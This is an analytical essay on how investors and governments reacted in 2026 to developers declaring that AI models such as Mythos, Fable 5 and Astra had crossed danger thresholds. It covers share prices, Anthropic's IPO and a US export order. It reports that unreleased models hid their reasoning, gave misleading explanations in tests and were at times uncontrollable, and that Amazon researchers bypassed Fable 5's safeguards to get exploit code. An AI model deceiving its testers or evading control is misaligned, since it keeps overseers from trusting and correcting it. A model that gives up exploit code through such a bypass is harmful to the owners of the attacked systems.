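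CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were also partners in Project Glasswing, so they had access to Mythos Preview, which most of their competitors did not. If investors had valued that access highly, the partners' shares should have fallen less. On 9 April the two fell an average of 5.7%, while Zscaler and SentinelOne, which were not launch partners, fell an average of 8.4%. But analysts had recently disagreed about Zscaler's prospects for other reasons, and SentinelOne alone fell 5.4%, slightly less than the partners' average.

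### Studies of many releases

One day's price moves can always have another explanation, so economists prefer to average over many events. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) is the largest such study. It uses records covering 380 trillion tokens between January 2024 and April 2026 from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The study combines weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into a single measure of growth in AI use. It then estimates an "AI beta" for each listed company, which is how strongly the company's share price moves with that measure.

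In the five days around a release by a leading developer, companies with high AI betas outperformed those with low ones by 1.7%, significant at the 1% level. Adjusting for six common influences on share prices, such as company size and recent momentum, reduced the difference to 0.9%, significant only at the 10% level. Prices responded less to releases by other developers.

For comparison, the fifth of companies with the highest AI betas beat the lowest fifth by 0.34% in an average week without a major release. Releases therefore seem to matter, and investors seem to care whether a model comes from a leading developer. But Borri and colleagues compared companies that gain from AI with companies that don't, rather than Anthropic with OpenAI. They could not have compared those two directly, because neither had listed shares during the period. Their records also cover only about 2% of the world's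 AI use and probably overrepresent software developers.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) includes smaller event studies of announcements about what AI agents can do. Gong calls these studies intentionally exploratory and uses them to illustrate how such announcements change investors' expectations about different companies.

Neither study separates declarations that a model has crossed a danger threshold from ordinary launches. A follow-up could compare major releases with and without a declaration, but there were only about half a dozen prominent declarations between May 2025 and April 2026, and a sample that small could detect only a large effect. If the five-day difference between high-beta and low-beta companies had a standard deviation of 3 points across releases (an invented figure), the average over six releases would have a standard error of about 1.2 points (3/√6).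 A declaration would then have to add roughly 2.4 points to the effect of a normal release to be distinguishable from chance.

An analyst would struggle to use share prices to measure how investors responded to the biological declarations of 2025 and the Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had no share price at the time. Google did, but it published its notice about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in the model card for a new product, so the effect of the warning on its shares would be hard to separate from that of the launch.

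The share price of a listed company that owns part of a private developer is a poor guide to how investors value the developer after a declaration. If a company worth $3 trillion holds a $60 billion stake in a developer, and a declaration raises the developer's value by 10%, the stake gains $6 billion. That is 0.2% of the listed company's value, which is hard to distinguish from a normal day's price movement.

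### What investors paid for Anthropic

Private investors set a price for developers only when a company raises money. In early April 2026 Anthropic's valuation was about $380 billion. Its later Series H funding round valued it at $965 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, whose publisher builds its product partly on Claude. These two figures and the date of the Mythos announcement are not enough to show that the warning caused the increase.

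Revenue growth explains most of the increase in Anthropic's valuation from $380 billion to $965 billion. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) reported in April that the company's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion after growing 58% in March alone, which implies about $19 billion at the end of February. In May the company put it at $47 billion. If investors agreed on the $380 billion valuation in about February, they paid 20 times annualised revenue, compared with 20.5 times at $965 billion. The multiple barely rose, so it doesn't show that Mythos raised the valuation. Mythos may still have helped, because investors often pay a lower multiple as a company gets bigger, and some of the new revenue may have come from customers whom the announcement impressed.

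Some investors later lowered their valuation of Anthropic for reasons that had little to do with danger. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reported that they cut it from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion shortly before the company published its prospectus in October, after it disclosed financial details at an investor event. Quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 145% to 45%. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) blamed the slowdown partly on the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', writing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that users had disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that Astra was impressive. If he is right, investors did respond to a change in who was ahead, which they learned about through sales.

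Mowshowitz also mentioned customers' problems with data retention for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic keeps all traffic on that model for 30 days to monitor for misuse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. This safeguard, which Anthropic added because the model was so capable, may have put off some customers who would have paid for the model.

Professional analysts gave capability leads fairly little weight. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note by a financial data company, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, so between a sixteenth and a quarter of it would remain after two years. PitchBook considered Anthropic's main advantage to be Claude Code, its programming tool, which large companies have built into their own systems and would find difficult to replace. An investor who accepts this would value Anthropic only slightly more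 after a declaration, even one that proved it was ahead that month.

Some coverage treated caution as a drawback. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could discount the stock because of this.

Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful competitors, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also said it could not guarantee that it would correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict. Investors could therefore lose money if Anthropic restricts a model or if it fails to restrict one that it should have.

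Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that a serious incident involving any company's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. If so, Anthropic's investors had a reason to dislike the news that OpenAI's Astra was Critical, whichever company was ahead.

One shouldn't read too much into these passages, because American law requires companies to list the risks to investors. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. But Anthropic's was unusually long, at 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. It also included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," a phrase Nolan (2026) put at the top of *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

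### Did withholding Mythos cost Anthropic anything?

Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares when it announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. People who believe the warning can point to the sales Anthropic gave up by withholding its best model. The company depends heavily on new models, since more than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. It would be strange to give up sales over a danger it had made up.

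The opposing argument is that the publicity was worth more than the sales. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, told Nolan that Project Glasswing was both a responsible safety initiative and very good for Anthropic's brand, because it "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world." Nolan concluded that Anthropic was "ahead on capability" and increasingly close to the customers it wanted. Her conclusion is one of the clearest statements that the Mythos announcement made Anthropic look like the leader, but she based it on the company's benchmark scores, not on its decision to withhold the model.

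Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's concern about misuse but suspected that the company also lacked the chips to sell Mythos widely. If so, Anthropic gave up less revenue by holding Mythos back than it seems. Suppose Mythos needs five times as much computing per token as Claude Opus and sells for five times the price, roughly the premium early estimates suggested. A company with no spare chips would have to turn away Opus customers to sell Mythos, and would earn the same from either model.

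Even if Anthropic had enough chips to sell Mythos to everyone, restricting it probably cost little compared with what the company was worth. Anthropic was earning $30 billion a year, or $2.5 billion a month. If selling Mythos to everyone would have increased this by a fifth, the restriction cost about $1 billion over the roughly two months before Anthropic released Fable 5, a more capable model, to the public. That is about 0.3% of a $380 billion valuation. If the announcement raised investors' estimate of the company's value by more than that, existing shareholders gained overall. The restriction could therefore have paid for itself, but this doesn't show that Anthropic imposed it for that reason.

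The timing only loosely supports the view that the announcement was promotional. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), eight weeks after the announcement, but didn't sell shares to the public until November. By then investors could judge the company by newer models and two more quarters of revenue, and OpenAI had been selling a model with similar hacking ability since April.

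Anthropic's behaviour closer to the share sale is harder to reconcile with the idea that it used fear to attract investors. At the beginning of September, when it seemed about to publish its prospectus, it was trying to relax some of the safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described Anthropic's message as commercially friendly, while OpenAI, which was further from a listing, sounded more worried. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the prospectus because it wanted to sound like a normal company. If talking about danger were a good way to sell shares, Anthropic should have done it most at this point. Such talk may well have helped to sell the product to security departments, the kind of promotion that Shakarian described.

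### The fall below the offer price

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in its IPO. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17. On 24 November they fell below $83 for the first time and were at one point about 13% below the previous day's close, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026).

On the same day, Axios reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were afraid of their companies' unreleased models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises the report, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Some of the models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations during tests, and they had become difficult or, at times, impossible to control. Some insiders wanted new training to stop. Anthropic replied that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us," and OpenAI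 said its new safety requirements could delay releases.

It is uncertain whether Axios published its report before or after Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price of US$83. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) was already reporting the fall at 7:13 a.m. New York time, before the market opened. If Axios published later than that, its report can't have pushed the shares below $83, though it could have added to the losses during the day. The shares had also been falling since their debut. They lost about $21 from Thursday's close to Tuesday's low, including nearly $10 by Monday evening.

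There was plenty of other news:

| News around 24 November | Why it might lower the price |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and president had each sold more than $280 million of shares | Investors may take sales by insiders as a bad sign |
| Banks running the sale had used their option to buy extra shares | This removed a possible source of support for the price |
| Nvidia had brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive | He favours openly available models, which compete with Claude |
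| Technology shares had dropped the week before, and interest rates were rising | Investors were less willing to pay high prices, and data centres could cost more |

The first two items come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, which also reported that Anthropic was worth about 40 times its sales over the previous year. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* did mention public concern about AI safety, but tied it to the year's hacking incidents. Neither article mentioned the Axios report. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reported that Peter Andersen, an investment manager, thought the shares had been too expensive from the start, and that analysts at Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush remained positive about the company.

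An event study can't settle the matter, because Anthropic's shares had traded for only three days, far too short a period to estimate α and β. Those days were also unusual. On Monday, Huang's return lifted Nvidia's shares by 31% and gave the S&P 500 its biggest gain since April 2025, but Anthropic's shares did not rise with the market.

Even if the Axios report frightened some investors, it gave them no obvious reason to change their view of who was ahead, since employees of both companies had described similar problems. The report could make a shareholder more hopeful or less, because a powerful unreleased model could bring future sales but may never reach the market if its developer can't control it. OpenAI was also still private, so there was no second share price to show whether investors thought one company had the worse problem.

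## How governments responded

Investors could judge Mythos only from the outside. A government can ask to test a model before release and may be able to take one off the market, and the American government did both in 2026.

An official who learns that a model has crossed a danger threshold might conclude that the model is dangerous, that its developer is ahead of other developers, or that the developer's country is ahead of other countries. These conclusions call for different policies. If the model is dangerous, banks and hospitals should fix their software faster, whoever built it. If one developer is ahead, officials have a reason to single out that company, by asking it for briefings or restricting only its product. If one country is ahead, its government has a reason to keep the model from foreign rivals, since export controls achieve little once those rivals can get the same ability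 elsewhere. An official's actions can therefore be evidence of what the official believes, though politics and habit also influence them.

### Warnings to the banks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met privately with the heads of some of the largest American banks on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Many of the executives were already in Washington, but the timing suggests officials knew about the model before the public did.

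Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that Bessent and Powell wanted banks to protect themselves against Mythos "and potential similar models." Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television and gave much the same reason, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). These accounts show that officials thought the model was dangerous. If they were already planning for similar models, they probably didn't expect Anthropic to be the only company with such a model for long.

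Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, came closer to saying that one company had pulled ahead. In New York on 14 April, he said that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026)). Britain's AISI had published its test of the model, Mythos, the day before, so he may have had more evidence than Anthropic's word. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, a body of financial authorities from many countries. At his request, Anthropic agreed to brief the board's members on the weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences (CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026)), so he evidently thought the company knew something that regulators did not.

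Some official activity that month had little to do with Mythos. Nine days after the announcement, The Star published *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), but the tests concern "herding," when many traders' AI systems sell at once and deepen a fall in prices. Not everyone in finance shared the alarm about Mythos. An industry group convened by the Bank of England met on 22 April to discuss it and said the sector was "prepared," according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

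On 15 May the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority issued a joint statement about AI models in general, without naming any developer. They said current models could already outdo a skilled human attacker, faster and at lower cost, and that firms should find and fix flaws more quickly. By then AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview at some hacking tasks. This may explain why the officials wrote about several models, although regulators often avoid naming companies. The statement supports the conclusion that these models are dangerous, but not any conclusion about who leads.

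The same is true of the international responses listed in *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), written for the Bank for International Settlements. In May the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors promised to share more information and to map the cyber risks of AI models. On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged leaders to patch software faster and expose fewer systems to attack.

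All of these actions came before July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so that incident can't have caused them. It is harder to tell what prompted later reactions. In an open letter to the *Daily Mail*, Bailey called for stronger international coordination, but he was answering an article about the break-in (Investment International's *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*). In a letter to G20 finance ministers, made public on 31 August, he called frontier AI "the most immediate concern from a financial stability perspective," according to CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets*. He wrote it after the break-in, and it appeared three weeks after OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical. Either event could have influenced him, but he had been worried about AI and hacking since April.

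### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The most drastic government response came in June. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model available to vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for such a model.

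Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to express concern, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

The table combines dates from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) with the account of the first day in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

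| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company. It did not do so. |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's order arrived, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. |
| 26 June | The department allowed approved US organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. |
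| 30 June | The department withdrew the controls. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 became available again worldwide. |

The controls took effect three days after Fable 5 went on sale and lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed them at President Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). His letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign national, including people living in the United States and the company's own staff. The letter did not formally order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. When Amodei realised this and phoned Lutnick that night, Lutnick told him that taking the models offline was the goal.

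Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a single company that it needs a licence. The department often sends these letters to companies that export chips or chipmaking equipment to China. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export rule also allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

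Lawyers doubted that these powers covered a chatbot, because the model stays on the company's servers when a user abroad sends a question and gets an answer. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that access might give away the technology, because a foreign competitor can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation.

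The essay finds this reply weak. Under the same rules, showing a program's source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but sharing the compiled version does not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later.

Reporters who saw the letter disagreed about whether it gave a reason. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) says he acted because officials feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Both accounts are defensible, because Lutnick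 named the risk that the export rule requires but did not explain how Fable 5 created it.

Of all the reasons officials gave in these months, stopping Chinese intelligence from using an American model comes closest to implying that the United States was ahead. A government has little reason to do this unless the model offers something China can't already get. But Lutnick did not say this in the passages reporters quoted, and a worldwide ban was a strange way to act on that concern, since it also cut off allies.

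### What Anthropic's own claims contributed

Amazon's warning seems to have triggered the order, although officials later played this down. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). He said such evaluations were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. An official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the problem needed attention. If those tests came before the letter, the testers had about a day to run them.

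Anthropic argued that the bypass was trivial. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, it said other public models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass. It later reported that GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8 had all found them, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

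If the government had been reacting only to what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, it would have had the same reason to restrict all of those models. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Officials therefore seem to have feared the hacking ability that the safeguards were meant to block, which they knew about largely because Anthropic had spent two months describing it. Fortune (2026) reports that officials insisted the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. Mayer Brown doubted the order's legal basis but thought the models' reported abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis.

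This left Anthropic with the awkward task of persuading officials that its underlying model was ahead of everyone else's and that the public product built on it was no more dangerous than competitors' products. Both can be true only if the safeguards hold, and Amazon had just got past one of them. Even when Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and therefore "uniquely attractive" to attackers.

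Officials had other reasons to distrust the company. The White House said the administration had threatened export controls some weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave Mythos to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without being threatened. The government had also put Anthropic on a national security blacklist in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A White House official said this dispute was unrelated, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that some observers suspected the government of targeting the company.

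Bad relations with Anthropic probably made the response harsher. One administration official said of the company, "They screwed us," and others complained that it had at first refused to treat the bypass as a real problem, a claim the source close to the company denied. But bad relations don't explain why the government also asked OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the administration over Mythos, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month. OpenAI had to start with a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government.

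### The terms of return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they tried to show that they had already solved the problem. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, told them the changes weren't good enough, according to the official who spoke to Axios. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

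Anthropic gives a more flattering account of the testing, saying that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong." The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a weakness that officials want fixed. But this report of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic, which needed CAISI's approval.

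Lutnick's terms mostly concerned the future. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also publicly promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to test them. These terms gave officials, who had acted on one disputed report in June, a way to get better evidence next time.

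Some European lawmakers said that Washington had shown it held a "kill switch" and that the European Union needed its own AI. They inferred from the shutdown, rather than from anything Anthropic had declared, that the United States was ahead, or at least that Europe depended on it.

### Governments run their own tests

Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials complained that Anthropic had not honoured the order. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 only a week after the order was signed, and federal agencies had until August to set up a formal process. Anthropic says it worked with the government to test the safeguards and received explicit approval to release the model.

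Government testers can compare several companies' models directly, but whether they find a leader, and how large its lead looks, depends on the tasks they choose. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos on AISI's expert-level exercises, and Aldasoro and colleagues cited this result when they concluded that Mythos's abilities did not appear to be unique. But Mythos Preview was well ahead on ExploitBench, which CAISI also uses.

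Mosk reports that Claude Opus 4.8, the best Claude model available to the public at the time, scored 38.1 on ExploitBench, slightly below GPT-5.5. On this test, therefore, Anthropic led only with its restricted model. The public models matter more to an official worried about criminals, while the restricted model matters more to one worried about which company will lead next year.

Bailey also changed the evidence he cited. In April he had talked about what Anthropic might have found. In a later letter to Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, he cited AISI's test of GPT-5.5 and wrote that frontier AI had shown "in testing environments" that it could plan and carry out attacks by itself (Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). This claim is more limited and rests on a published test.

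The Fable dispute showed that governments also need to measure safeguards. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a safeguard bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on added ability because much weaker models could do the same things. A common scale would have been useful in June, but officials have reason to be wary of one written by a company whose product had just been withdrawn.

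OpenAI's public account of Astra gives less detail about the government's role. When OpenAI rated the model Critical on 1 September, it mentioned outside testers but named no government body among them, so readers could not tell whether officials had checked the rating or first learned of it from the announcement.

### What officials could infer about China

Evidence that American models are dangerous doesn't show that China lacks equivalents. Mosk reports that independent evaluations found the Chinese models available during his study to be behind Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. This is evidence that an American company led in these skills, but not that the United States led in AI generally. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 also shows that a lead can disappear on easier work, since Kimi K2.7 could do everything in Amazon's report.

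A less capable model may still be a threat if it is cheap. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a complete attack takes about 100 million tokens, which would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with models such as Grok or China's DeepSeek. At $7,500 per attempt and the 3-in-10 success rate that AISI first measured for Mythos Preview, each success would cost $25,000. An attacker paying $75 per attempt would spend about the same per success with a model that succeeded once in 333 attempts.

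This calculation shows that officials need to know how often the cheaper model succeeds, as well as how many months it is behind. DeepSeek's models may not succeed as often as in the calculation, because a weak model may get stuck at the same step every time and a real target might notice hundreds of failed attacks.

Mosk found evidence that China's government did not respond to Mythos by keeping software flaws in Chinese products secret. It might have done so because an American company now had a powerful tool for exploiting them. If China had tightened its disclosure rules, Chinese firms would have published fewer flaws in their own products, and independent bodies abroad would have published a larger share. After the launch, Chinese firms published more, and the independent bodies' share did not change. This doesn't show what Chinese officials thought of the American announcements.

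### What a developer gains and risks

Anthropic's experience shows that an alarming announcement can quickly win a company political influence. The government blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026. After the Mythos announcement in April, Bessent worked with the White House chief of staff to re-engage the company, according to Axios. Anthropic said on 30 June that it had spent the previous ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind the executive order, so this work began around 21 April, two weeks after the announcement. Officials had a practical reason to talk to Anthropic because it had the model they were worried about.

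Anthropic had helped to shape the order Trump signed, but the government still shut down the company's best models ten days later. The direct cost was probably small for a company of its size. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May was $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. If Fable 5 would have added a tenth to that, losing it for 19 days cost about $245 million, or 0.025% of the company's $965 billion valuation. The threat of another shutdown could cost much more, especially abroad, where customers may hesitate to build their businesses on a model that Washington can switch off.

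A developer that saw what happened to Anthropic might say less about its next model. Advertising an exceptional hacking ability gives officials grounds for restricting the model and makes it harder to claim later that the model is ordinary. But keeping quiet works only if nobody else can find out. Amazon reported a weakness in Fable 5 after testing it, and government testers may discover a dangerous ability that the developer hasn't declared. Developers therefore gain less from silence as governments do more of their own testing.

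Kessler was asked at the July hearing whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, given that the June order is voluntary. He answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order. That gives developers a reason to show officials a powerful model privately before release, but much less reason to tell the public.
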